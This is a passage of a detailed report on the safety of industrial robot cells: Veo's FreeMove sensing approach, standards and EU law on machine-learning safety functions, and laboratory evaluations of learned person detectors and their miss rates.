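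Veo did not succeed commercially despite its certification. It released a redesigned computer in October 2022 (Veo Robotics, *Announcing Our New and Improved High-Performance Engine*, 2022) and raised another $29 million in early 2023. On 19 July 2024 the warehouse automation company Symbotic acquired Veo's assets for $8.7 million. *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* (Crowe, 2024) puts Veo's total funding at $57 million, more than six times the sale price. The three founders moved to Symbotic, which said it would build FreeMove into its warehouse system (Symbotic, 2024). None of these sources gives a safety problem as a reason for the sale.

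### Empty, occupied or unknown

The failure analysis covers components, so it can't show that the software will detect a worker in dark clothes behind a pallet. Veo addressed this problem in two patent applications from 2018 and in interviews with its founders.

Like laser scanners, these infrared sensors can fail to detect dark fabric. Many systems treat a missing signal as empty space, so a worker in a black jacket could be left off the map. Vu told Automation World that dividing space into empty and occupied is inadequate for safety, because a person can be present without appearing in the data. FreeMove added a third state, unknown, and treated unknown space as occupied.

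*Detecting and Classifying Workspace Regions for Safety Monitoring* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes software that divides the cell into small cubes, for instance 5 cm across, and follows the line of sight from each pixel into the cell.

1. If the pixel receives a strong enough signal, the light has hit something. The cubes between the sensor and that surface are empty, the cube at the surface is occupied, and every cube behind it is unknown.
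2. If the signal is too weak, every cube along the line is unknown, as far as the boundary of the cell.
3. A cube counts as empty in the end only if at least one sensor has found it empty. A stricter version requires two.
4. Only empty cubes can belong to a safe zone.

The sensors therefore don't need to detect light from the black jacket. A sensor would classify the space around the jacket as empty only if it received a reflection from something behind it, usually the floor, and the worker's body blocks that light. For this reason, the second patent application, *Dynamically Determining and Monitoring Workspace Safe Zones Using Semantic Representations of Workpieces* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2018), recommends tilting the sensors slightly downwards so that most lines of sight end at the floor.

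The system works like a light curtain, with reflections from the floor in place of the beams. A trained model might fail to detect a kneeling worker in a welding mask, but this system treats the worker as a region that no sensor can confirm is empty.

Some space is always hidden behind the robot, the machines or the people. If the rule were applied strictly, all of that space would count as occupied and the robot could often hardly move. Vu described this strict version to Automation World. The patent applications call it potentially too conservative and propose a refinement in which hidden space counts as occupied only if someone could have reached it.

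The software tracks how each hidden region formed. If the region touches an entrance to the cell or space that is already occupied, a person might have moved into it. The software then extends the suspect area through the hidden space at the speed a person could move, and clears space only when a sensor finds it empty. In the patent applications, suspect space "infects" its surroundings. Sobalvarro told Modern Machine Shop that the product assumes a speed of 2 metres per second and treats any hidden volume a little larger than a loaf of bread as suspect.

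The refinement requires assumptions that the strict rule did not. The system would not have detected the entry of someone who was already hiding in the cell at start-up. The patent applications assume that nothing is intruding at start-up, so someone has to check the cell first, as with a fence.

### Ruling out the robot and the workpiece

FreeMove did have to recognise the equipment in the cell, including the robot arm, the part in its gripper and the table underneath. If it had treated any of these as a possible person, it would never have let the arm move, because each is part of the arm or right next to it.

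The patent application on workpieces describes how to do this for the arm. The software gets the joint positions from the robot's controller, calculates the arm's shape from them, and removes the matching points from the map. If the controller reports a wrong position, some of the arm's points stay on the map. They look like a foreign object right next to the robot, so the system stops the robot, which is a safe failure.

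The application proposes several methods for recognizing workpieces. The software can compare objects with a stored model and accept only an accurate match. It can also require a workpiece to enter at a particular place, such as the top of a conveyor belt, and then track it from there. The software treats anything that fails these tests as a person. If it loses track of an object, the robot goes into its safe state until a worker confirms, from a safe spot, that nothing foreign is present.

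FreeMove replaced the fence with a rule that unexplained space counts as a person, rather than with a model that recognises people. The rule covers hidden space as well as visible objects, except for places nobody could have reached. SafetyEYE used a simpler rule, under which anything in the zone counted, explained or not.

The difference changes what has to be proved for certification. A detector of people has to work for every posture, garment and lighting condition, and nobody can list them all, whereas a detector of workpieces only has to recognise a few objects whose shapes the factory knows exactly. If it fails to recognise a casting, the robot stops unnecessarily.

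The reverse error, in which the software mistakes a person for a casting, part of the robot or the background, is the dangerous one. It is less likely than missing a person, because a worker has to closely resemble a particular object, but the patent application still suggests forbidding people to enter the cell the way a workpiece does, for example by sitting on the conveyor.

People can also switch off protection in the application by marking a new stack of boxes as safe, or by declaring whole areas safe if something else guards them. Someone under pressure to keep production moving could mark the wrong object as safe, and the DGUV surveys of bypassed machines give little reason to assume that nobody would. Sobalvarro argued to Modern Machine Shop that FreeMove was safer than a fence, because a worker may climb a fence to retrieve something dropped behind it, whereas covering a camera only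 creates a hidden region and makes the system react. This is right about the camera, but it doesn't address the risk of marking the wrong object as safe.

### Whether FreeMove contained a trained model

Veo's public statements consistently distinguish its method from machine learning. *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®*, by Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg, contrasts the method with "Machine Learning driven approaches" and says that it can be shown always to fall back to safe conclusions in ambiguous situations. Modern Machine Shop reports that Sobalvarro said the system used AI but not machine learning. According to MIT Technology Review, the reason is that machine learning tends to be less predictable and harder to validate.

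The patent applications are less strict. One includes a claim to recognising workpieces with a neural network. The other discusses using several networks to tell workpieces from people. All of them would be tuned to err towards "person", and an object would count as human if any network classified it that way. According to the application, the result, "rather than identifying humans, identifies things that are definitely not humans".

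Patent applicants try to cover every version a competitor might build, so these passages are weak evidence about the product. The company's descriptions of the product are better evidence, and they all suggest that FreeMove's safety path contained no trained model. Sobalvarro did tell Demaitre that FreeMove "has classification" and could tell a person from a bird or a loose cable. That sounds like a person detector, but it also fits the other accounts if the software discarded objects too small to contain a person and matched the rest against known equipment. The certification announcement describes the computer in nearly the same way, as one that "knows what could be a human and what definitely isn't". The safety path very probably had no trained model, though the evidence comes from the people who built and sold the product.

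Sobalvarro gave two reasons for leaving machine learning out, of which the second is better. The first was that safety standards allow no statistical approach for triggering a safety measure. That is an overstatement, since the standard for laser scanners uses a minimum probability of detection. The second was that even very good machine learning might fail once in 10,000 times. In a cell with ten entries an hour, that would be one unprotected entry every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the maximum rate of dangerous failures allowed under PL d.

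The 2021 certificate is therefore poor evidence that a learned detector can meet PL d, because the makers of the system TÜV Rheinland accepted had worked hard to avoid needing such a detector.

### The cost of treating everything as a person

The rule treats a vehicle that brings parts to the robot as a worker, so the arm slows on every delivery, and this happens more often as factories add driverless vehicles. Half a year after FreeMove's certification, Himmelsbach and colleagues therefore proposed a shorter separation distance for non-human objects, on the grounds that a collision with a vehicle costs only money.

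Their proposal again requires the system to recognise people. If it mistakes a person for a vehicle, it applies the shorter distance and the robot may not stop in time. The opposite mistake slows the robot down unnecessarily.

It is hard for a sensor to distinguish a worker from a vehicle with certainty. A pressure-sensitive floor could confuse the two, because a worker carrying a load can put up to 60 kg on one foot and a light vehicle puts about 50 kg on each wheel. Thermal cameras did better, detecting a person at up to 4 metres in the paper's measurements. But clothing, helmets, masks and goggles weaken the heat signal, so a worker in full protective gear is the person most likely to be mistaken for a machine.

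Himmelsbach and colleagues also mention a different approach, in which the vehicle carries a printed code or transmits its position. The system then has to identify only the vehicle, and it still treats a worker without a code as a person. They chose the thermal cameras instead because this approach needs extra equipment, which small companies new to robots often lack.

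## What standards and law demand of a learned safety function, 2019 to 2027

A system that treats vehicles and workers differently has to recognise workers, and an assessor has to judge whether it does so well enough. For a long time the rules gave assessors little help, because they were written for sensors that a tester can check with a rod and software that engineers have specified in full.

### Software with a complete specification

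IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 2 covers the same range of hourly failure rates as PL d. The 2010 edition of its software part lists development techniques and states how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. One entry is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

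The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, not AI that finds people in an image, so it does not ban AI from every function that needs PL d. A developer may also use a technique that the standard advises against if the assessor accepts the reasons.

The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers cite as TR 5469, explains why. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence*. When TR 5469 came out, mature safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. An annex assesses which of IEC 61508's software techniques still work, one by one, and lists the entry on fault correction as under review.

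Under IEC 61508, engineers write down what the safety software must do, then trace each requirement forward to the code and tests and back again. An assessor can pick one requirement, such as switching off the outputs when two channels disagree, and find the code that implements it and the test that runs that code.

A person detector would be required to detect every person in the cell, and that requirement is hard to break down much further. TR 5469 gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians, where someone has to think of the person in a wheelchair. In practice, developers collect pictures, label the people in them and train a model until its output matches the labels, so the pictures take the place of the specification. If none of them shows a kneeling worker in a welding mask, an assessor can't discover the omission by looking for a missing requirement.

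Adding such pictures also makes testing harder. In ordinary safety software, developers try to keep protective measures separate so that they can test each one alone, but new training pictures can change the whole model. It may get better at detecting kneeling workers and worse at detecting workers on ladders, so the developer has to test everything again.

Test coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. IEC 61508 includes tests that run every statement and every branch of the code. A typical network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can run nearly all of its code without showing how the network will handle the next one. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), the German accident insurers' journal, concludes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove AI systems safe, because tiny changes in conditions sometimes change the output greatly.

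Much of the old method still applies, because the libraries and machine code that run a model are ordinary software that developers can review as usual. But they cannot review the trained parameters line by line, and these contain nearly everything the detector has learned about people.

### Sensors without a product standard

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers safety-related sensors for protecting people where no product standard exists or the existing one lacks the necessary detail. Unlike a light curtain or a laser scanner, a radar, a new kind of 3D camera or a combination of several sensors may have no product standard. The manufacturer has to state what the sensor detects, in which surroundings and how dependably, and support this with analysis and tests.

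TR 5469 describes a partial answer to the problem of the missing specification. A developer can use TS 62998-1 and the light-curtain standard to divide the detection of people into measurable tasks, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Any technology, including AI, may produce these values.

This works well for distance, because a tester can measure the true distance and compare. It works less well for recognition, because no instrument measures whether a pixel belongs to a person. The tester has to rely on labelled pictures, and a good result on those does not show what the model will do with a posture that none of them contains.

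### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet. The AI can be part of the safety function, an ordinary safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. The report then sorts uses of AI into six usage levels. Applied to a robot cell, they might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
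|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A model detects a worker and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no such decisions | A model reports that a camera lens is getting dirty |
| B1 | Serves only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes part of the stopping logic |
| B2 | Serves only during development, with no automated decisions | A tool sorts test images |
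| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A motion planner makes protective stops more or less frequent |
| D | Lies outside and cannot affect it | A learned controller works behind a separate, fixed speed limit |

The report also puts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II or Class III. Additional methods can fill the gap for Class II, but no known methods can do so for Class III.

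At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow the existing standards, Class II technology needs suitable additional requirements, and Class III technology has no accepted way to comply. All three classes can be used at level D, because the safety function there does not depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning after the system goes into use.

A neural network's class under the scheme depends on its developer's safety argument, so the classification cannot replace that argument. The developer has to name the properties the model needs, find methods that secure them, and set acceptance criteria for data collection, training and operation. The model is in Class II if the argument holds and in Class III if it fails.

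### A person detector and a speed limit in the scheme

A learned person detector that stops the robot on its own belongs at level A1, the most demanding in the scheme. The code that runs it can be Class I, but the trained model is Class II at best.

Most of the additional work concerns data. It starts from the hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways someone could get hurt. For each hazardous situation, TR 5469 has four tests of the data:

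1. The data include the situation at all, for instance a worker kneeling beside the arm.
2. They cover its reasonable variations, such as poor light, winter clothes or a pallet in the way.
3. There are enough examples of each variation, and they differ enough from one another.
4. The model's output stays the same under changes that a human would consider irrelevant.

A model can pass the first three tests without having learned the right thing, so developers have to keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. Comparing two models is a weak substitute if both were trained on the same pictures.

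The report distinguishes testing the stopping function from testing recognition. An engineer can test the stopping function on site by triggering it many times and measuring the result. Testing recognition requires a large database of images, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required. This test gives a statistical bound on errors, not a hard upper limit, and the bound holds only if the test images resemble what the camera will see in the plant.

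TR 5469 suggests including rare and dangerous scenes in the test set in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate does not estimate the rate in the plant unless the engineer reweights the results by how often each scene occurs there.

A developer can also add a monitor that checks during operation whether an image resembles the training data. This would help with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data on which the model was trained and calibrated. The model's own confidence is a poor warning sign because, according to the report, classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs".

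If a laser scanner also protects the cell, the same detector can move to level C, which explicitly includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. The scanner provides the required protection and still stops the robot for cardboard boxes. The model only slows the robot earlier so that the scanner has to stop it less often.

A learned controller can also operate within a fixed limit. Suppose a trained model plans the arm's movements and commands a speed of 2 metres per second, but a simple, separate circuit limits the arm to 0.25. The developer then has to show that the circuit works and that the model cannot change it, but not that the model plans well. With enough separation, the controller is at level D, even if it is a Class III model that keeps learning. The report mentions a software sandbox as one form of separation.

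If such limits are tight, the arm does little more than follow the limiter, and the learned controller adds nothing. A position limit also has to allow for the arm's stopping distance. Control engineers do this with barrier functions, which keep the arm within a region from which it can always stop safely.

A fixed limit still depends on the information it uses. If the arm must slow down when a person is near, something has to detect the person. If a trained model does this, that model is again at level A1.

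### A successor in draft and a loan from the car industry

TR 5469 is informative, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose three parts will contain requirements, guidance and examples of application. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part keeps the same three relations between AI and safety functions. The series covers all types of AI, with specific material on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety.

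The specification is developing slowly. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to its record, the examples part was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft has to pass another ballot before publication. The finished specification will be voluntary.

Developers of machinery can draw on ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published for AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and covers the safety of AI from training data to operation on the road. Fraunhofer researchers have used it for a person detector in machinery.

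The most useful standard to borrow is ISO 21448, another car standard, which covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance, such as a detector missing a kneeling worker. However, following a car standard does not qualify a machine for a Performance Level, and a machinery assessor can ask for more.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It counts software as a safety component if the software fulfils a safety function and the manufacturer sells it separately.

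Makers of most machines may assess their own products. Makers of six kinds of product always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. The European Parliament's summary lists four mechanical kinds, such as vehicle lifts, and two that concern AI:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions;
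- machinery with built-in systems of this kind that nobody sells separately.

A company that sells a learned person detector to robot makers could fall under the first, and a robot maker that builds its own could fall under the second. In the second case, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

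A product belongs on this strict list if it poses a serious potential risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. Two of these fit machine learning well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. A product that meets a harmonised standard, such as ISO 10218 under the old directive, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can move a category to a less strict list, so the special treatment of AI need not be permanent.

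The regulation sets no maximum miss rate. Under the general safety requirements in its Annex III, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The system must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for one year. The boundary around a learned controller, which TR 5469 offers as guidance, is therefore partly law. According to the passage that IBF Solutions quotes, the risk assessment must also cover hazards from any foreseeable evolution of the machine's behaviour.

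Some parts of the regulation still give priority to physical guards. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected that a draft of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, would allow alternatives where guards are impractical, even though the regulation requires physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only lawful solution. The group agreed that the draft needed to align better with the regulation.

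### Models frozen after training

Most learned detectors stop learning before deployment. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector that no longer learns.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. In its reading of the law, a system's capacity to adapt matters more than when it learned. A frozen network still responds to new patterns in ways that nobody programmed, so it remains unpredictable. Almost every machine-learning safety component would then need the stricter treatment. Intertek has an interest in this answer because it sells assurance services for AI, but the argument deserves serious consideration.

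In a slide presentation, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) interprets the AI provisions narrowly, saying they exclude both systems that cannot learn or develop and systems that have already finished training.

The wording favours the narrow view. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes by itself, and a duty to assess "intended evolution" over the machine's life makes little sense for a model that cannot change. But Intertek's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a frozen model that misses kneeling workers is as dangerous as one that is still learning, and its maker has the same trouble showing that it will detect them.

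Under the narrow view, the automatic duty to involve a notified body would apply only to detectors that keep learning. TR 5469 rules these out for safety functions, because at levels A1 to C it accepts only models that have finished training. The duty would not cover models that have finished training, which are the ones companies want to sell.

The maker of a learned detector sold separately would apparently need a notified body on either reading of the regulation. The less strict list includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as the European Commission's minutes confirm. No harmonised standard appears to do this yet for a learned detector.

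The dispute matters to a robot maker that builds a frozen detector into its own machine. Industrial robots as such are on neither list, so on the narrow reading the maker could do its own assessment of the detector and declare that it conforms.

Official guidance had not settled the matter by November 2026. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and on 5 November its expert group approved four chapters covering subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The notified bodies' recommendations on the two AI categories do not address frozen models either.

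Even the finished guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear clause on seat belts in April 2026, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text. Courts would presumably do the same with the term "self-evolving".

### What changed in July 2026

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, stops the AI Act's detailed requirements from applying to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

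The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity.

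For up to eighteen months after January 2027, a maker may therefore have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation while the detailed AI requirements are still missing. The assessment routes stay the same, according to a UK Government memorandum. One of the notified bodies' recommendations is that they be able to check AI systems against the AI Act. It predates the change and presumably needs revision.

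The amendment also clarified what the AI Act means by a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a detector that stops a robot clearly qualifies. Features for convenience or better performance do not count unless their failure would endanger someone.

The AI Act's original 2024 wording treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. If that condition still holds and the narrow reading prevails, the maker of a robot with a built-in frozen detector could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI requirements due in 2028.

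### The evidence a manufacturer needs

Only the law is binding, but a manufacturer who ignores the standards must show in some other way that the product is safe. Existing standards may also give manufacturers less protection than before, because the European Commission is reviewing about 670 of them for use under the new regulation and will restrict those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer could then use a robot standard like ISO 10218 to support its case on stopping distances, but would still need other evidence that the trained model is safe.

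Changes made after sale need their own evidence. Under the regulation, a change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A planned update with a retrained model would not normally meet this definition, but if a notified body has certified the detector, the manufacturer must report changes that could affect its conformity. TR 5469 recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger retraining and which tests the developer will then repeat.

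In the table, the middle column contains legal duties. The right-hand column contains guidance, mostly from TR 5469, and voluntary standards.

| Evidence | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Guidance or voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Risk assessment for the intended use and foreseeable misuse | Detection broken down into measurable tasks |
| Operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is claimed to work | Limits of the machine's use | Measures of how well the tests cover those conditions |
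| Data | A description, where appropriate, if sensor data control safety-related operations; detailed AI rules due by August 2028 | Enough varied examples of every hazardous situation |
| Failure rate | No figure | PFHD for the required Performance Level; a statistical bound on the miss rate |
| Architecture | No particular design | ISO 13849-1 Categories; diverse channels or a fixed limit around the AI |
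| Behaviour on faults | No hazardous situation from a fault in hardware or logic | Checks for unfamiliar inputs and a fallback to the safe state |
| Validation | Proof of conformity, with a notified body where the law requires one | Separate test data, sized to the target failure rate |
| Control of changes | A log of safety software versions, kept for five years; a new assessment after a substantial modification | A retraining plan and repeated tests |

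## Learned person detectors in the laboratory, 2020 to 2026

Unlike a light curtain, a trained model can tell a parts cart from a worker, so the robot could keep working while the cart passes. Some models can also tell a hand from a head, which would let the robot move faster when only a hand is near. In both cases the robot saves time by moving when an ordinary sensor would have slowed or stopped it, so a wrong output from the model can injure someone.

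### Early prototypes

In 2020 researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, tested two standard detectors on people in different clothing, filmed from two viewpoints. In their paper, *Discussion of using Machine Learning for Safety Purposes in Human Detection*, they also considered how to validate such a system for industrial use.

*Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues that the University of York published around 2021, describes a camera above the cell and a model that draws one box around the worker and another around the robot. If the boxes overlap, the system slows the robot or warns the worker. The system discards any detection below a confidence threshold, which can easily err in the dangerous direction. With a threshold of 80 per cent, for instance, a worker detected with 70 per cent confidence counts as absent from that image. FreeMove, by contrast,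 assumed that anything it could not identify was a person. Wang and colleagues expect later images to make up for a missed detection, but they warn that the method "should not be relied upon as the sole safety system".

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a prototype developed in Bogotá and Luxembourg. The team mounted a camera 3.45 metres above a small robot arm. The arm stopped if a person came within 0.8 metres of its base and ran at half speed if the person was between 0.8 and 1.55 metres away. The team's risk assessment required PL c.

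On 900 frames of video, the system was 97.9 per cent accurate for the zone nearest the robot. That figure includes every frame in which it correctly reported the zone empty. It correctly placed 91.5 per cent of the people who were in that zone and missed the rest, mostly because the model did not detect them at all. In the outermost zone it missed more than 40 per cent of people, partly because the camera had no depth data at the edges of the image. Those misses matter less, since the robot may run at full speed when people are that far away.

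### A speed limit for each part of the body

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, combined distance monitoring with force limiting. Their robot runs at up to 1.6 metres per second while everyone is far away. When someone comes close, it keeps moving but slows to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for the body part at risk.

To find the speed limit near each body part, Bricher and Müller drove the arm into a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. For their screwdriving task, the resulting limits were 50 mm per second near the head or lower legs, 100 near the hands, arms or chest, and 200 near the thighs. The robot then tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs there. They timed ten runs with each of four types of model, all using one camera that records both colour and depth.

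| Safeguard | What the model outputs | Longest delay | Walking distance in that time | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | A box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | An outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
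| Laser scanner | No model | – | – | 27.0 s |
| Constant low speed | No model | – | – | 35.1 s |

The two models that distinguish body parts cut the cycle time by just over 15 per cent compared with the laser scanner, although one of them had the longest delay of all. The reduction may not come from distinguishing body parts, because these two models also located people more precisely, which shortens the separation distance.

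Distinguishing body parts also creates a new way to fail, because if the model mistakes a head for a thigh, the robot may move four times as fast as it should. In separate accuracy tests with one person, pose estimation gave no usable position for the right upper arm in 31 per cent of samples when the person stood 2.5 metres from the camera. Body-part segmentation lost the left forearm in 41 per cent of samples when the person sat 5.5 metres away with arms stretched out. Whole-body models did better. Body segmentation never lost the person, and body recognition lost the person in 7 per cent of samples when the person was lifting boxes.

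The journal published Bricher and Müller's paper with its reviews. One reviewer objected that the system had no fail-safe recovery if the computer running the model failed or the model misclassified someone, and that the manuscript did not address ISO 13849 and IEC 61508. Another found no validation of redundancy. A third considered delays of 300 to 800 milliseconds too long for people and robots working together, and doubted that the public image collections used for training resembled a factory.

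The revised paper discusses both standards, but the first reviewer still found compliance "discussed conceptually but not demonstrated rigorously" and asked for the work to be presented as a feasibility study. The final version does so and describes the framework as "not a certified or deployable safety system". It also acknowledges that one person doing one task is a narrow basis for general conclusions. The time saving is believable for that task, but the experiment hardly tested whether the models detect people reliably enough.

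### Stopping for people but not for vehicles

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, describes a laboratory version of a production hall with a robot arm in the middle. People walk around it, sometimes carrying things, and driverless vehicles deliver goods. The arm must stop for a person but continue for a vehicle, since a collision between the two machines would injure nobody. The vehicles have their own safety functions, which don't use AI, to stop them when they meet people.

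Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth from different angles, so that a person hidden from one may be visible to another. A publicly available type of object detector searches the images for people and vehicles. The developers followed the steps in the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. They defined the operating domain in detail, including a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, then collected images to cover it.

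They also searched for scenes in which such detectors struggle, and repeated the search whenever they found a new weakness. The resulting test set has 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled persons, some partly hidden or completely covered. The detector missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of about 0.25. The test set was deliberately hard, and the rate would probably be much lower on an ordinary factory shift, because most people there are upright and in plain view.

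The target was PL b, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. That is modest for a robot, since the default for such a stop in ISO 10218 is PL d, whose limit is ten times as strict.

### Nine frames in a row

A detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test images is nowhere near PL b. Kurzidem and colleagues propose to close the gap by combining successive frames. If the arm stops as soon as any frame shows a person, the system fails only when the detector misses that person in every frame. They require

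(miss rate)ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

where n is the number of frames. Eight frames give 0.2518⁸, or about 0.000016, which is slightly too high. Nine give about 0.000004, so they conclude that nine are enough.

By this formula, each additional frame makes the detector four times as reliable, so eleven frames would meet the limit for PL d. That number is suspiciously low, and the calculation has two faults.

One problem is that the limit for PL b is a rate per hour, whereas 0.000004 is a probability for one window of nine frames. If the cameras deliver 25 frames a second, a window lasts 0.36 seconds, and an hour in which someone is present contains 10,000 windows. The detector would then fail about 0.04 times per hour of a person's presence, or once every 25 hours. This rate is about 4,000 times the limit.

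The estimated rate is lower if the arm stays stopped until someone resets it, because only the first window after each entry then matters. With ten entries an hour, the rate is about 0.00004 per hour, still four times the limit. Increasing the number of frames to fifteen would meet the hourly limit even with someone present all the time, provided that a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely.

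The more serious fault is that Kurzidem and colleagues' calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent, a condition they state themselves and equate with having no systematic errors. Directly afterwards they show two systematic errors from their own tests, one involving a person bending down to tie a shoe and the other a person mostly hidden by a box. Someone tying a shoe is still bent over 0.36 seconds later, so the same error can recur across frames.

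Two imaginary detectors show how much depends on this:

- One misses every person in a random quarter of the frames. Nine frames in a row then fail about four times in a million.
- The other misses a quarter of the people in every frame and never misses anyone else. Nine frames fail for a quarter of the people, and so would nine thousand.

Both would produce about 1,900 misses on the Fraunhofer test set, so the measured miss rate is compatible with failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about 60,000. A real detector lies between the two, and using more frames cannot reduce its failure probability below the share of people it persistently misses. If one entry in 10,000 involves such a person and people enter ten times an hour, the system fails 0.001 times an hour, a hundred times the limit for PL b.

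Research on cars supports the pessimistic view. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detections are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It proposes that tracking software should allow for objects that are present but temporarily undetectable. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided collisions more often as its detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but higher rates made no further difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more than the detection rate.

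*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a safety case that addresses such gaps. In it, the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, which is the event the designers guard against, and five more misses lead to a crash. For the robot arm too, the lengths of runs of missed frames would be more informative than the overall miss rate.

Waiting for more frames also takes time. If the detector first finds someone in the ninth frame, that person has been walking for 0.36 seconds and has covered nearly 0.6 metres, while the robot has been moving too. For the arm in the earlier worked example, which moves at 1.5 metres per second, the separation distance would grow from 1.57 to about 2.7 metres, not counting image-processing time. The rule also causes more unnecessary stops, because a single false detection stops the arm.

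### Which people the detectors miss

Kurzidem and colleagues sort the dangerous cases into occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance. In occlusion, something such as a box the person is carrying hides part or all of them. More cameras help, and so do models that look for individual body parts. The other two are harder to deal with because the person may be in full view of every camera.

**Unusual poses.** Most public image collections show people standing or walking, so models learn mainly from those poses. Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews building solar plants, has studied the detection of kneeling and bending workers. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same human figures, first standing and then in poses collected from real images. Their detector found 54.6 per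 cent of the standing figures and about 17 percentage points fewer in the collected poses.

A crouching figure is also smaller in the image, which could have explained the drop. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared figures at equal height, using 130 people who were not crowded together. The gap was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 when they shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the others, so size explains only part of it. The exact numbers are weak evidence about factory systems, because the last stage of the detector's training used only 200 construction images, and replacing one set of artificial humans with another also changed its results by 17 points.

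Agarwal and colleagues also found that kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only about 2 per cent of the examples in the company's collection. One reason seems to be that the labelling software discards any example in which it cannot estimate the positions of the person's joints with enough certainty. Low poses passed this filter at between a quarter and two thirds of the rate for other poses, depending on how the researchers identified them. They haven't yet checked the discarded images by hand. If the finding holds, a developer preparing data for an assessor could film kneeling workers for months and still train on very few of them. The researchers suggest keeping usable pictures of people for training the detector even when the pose estimate is poor.

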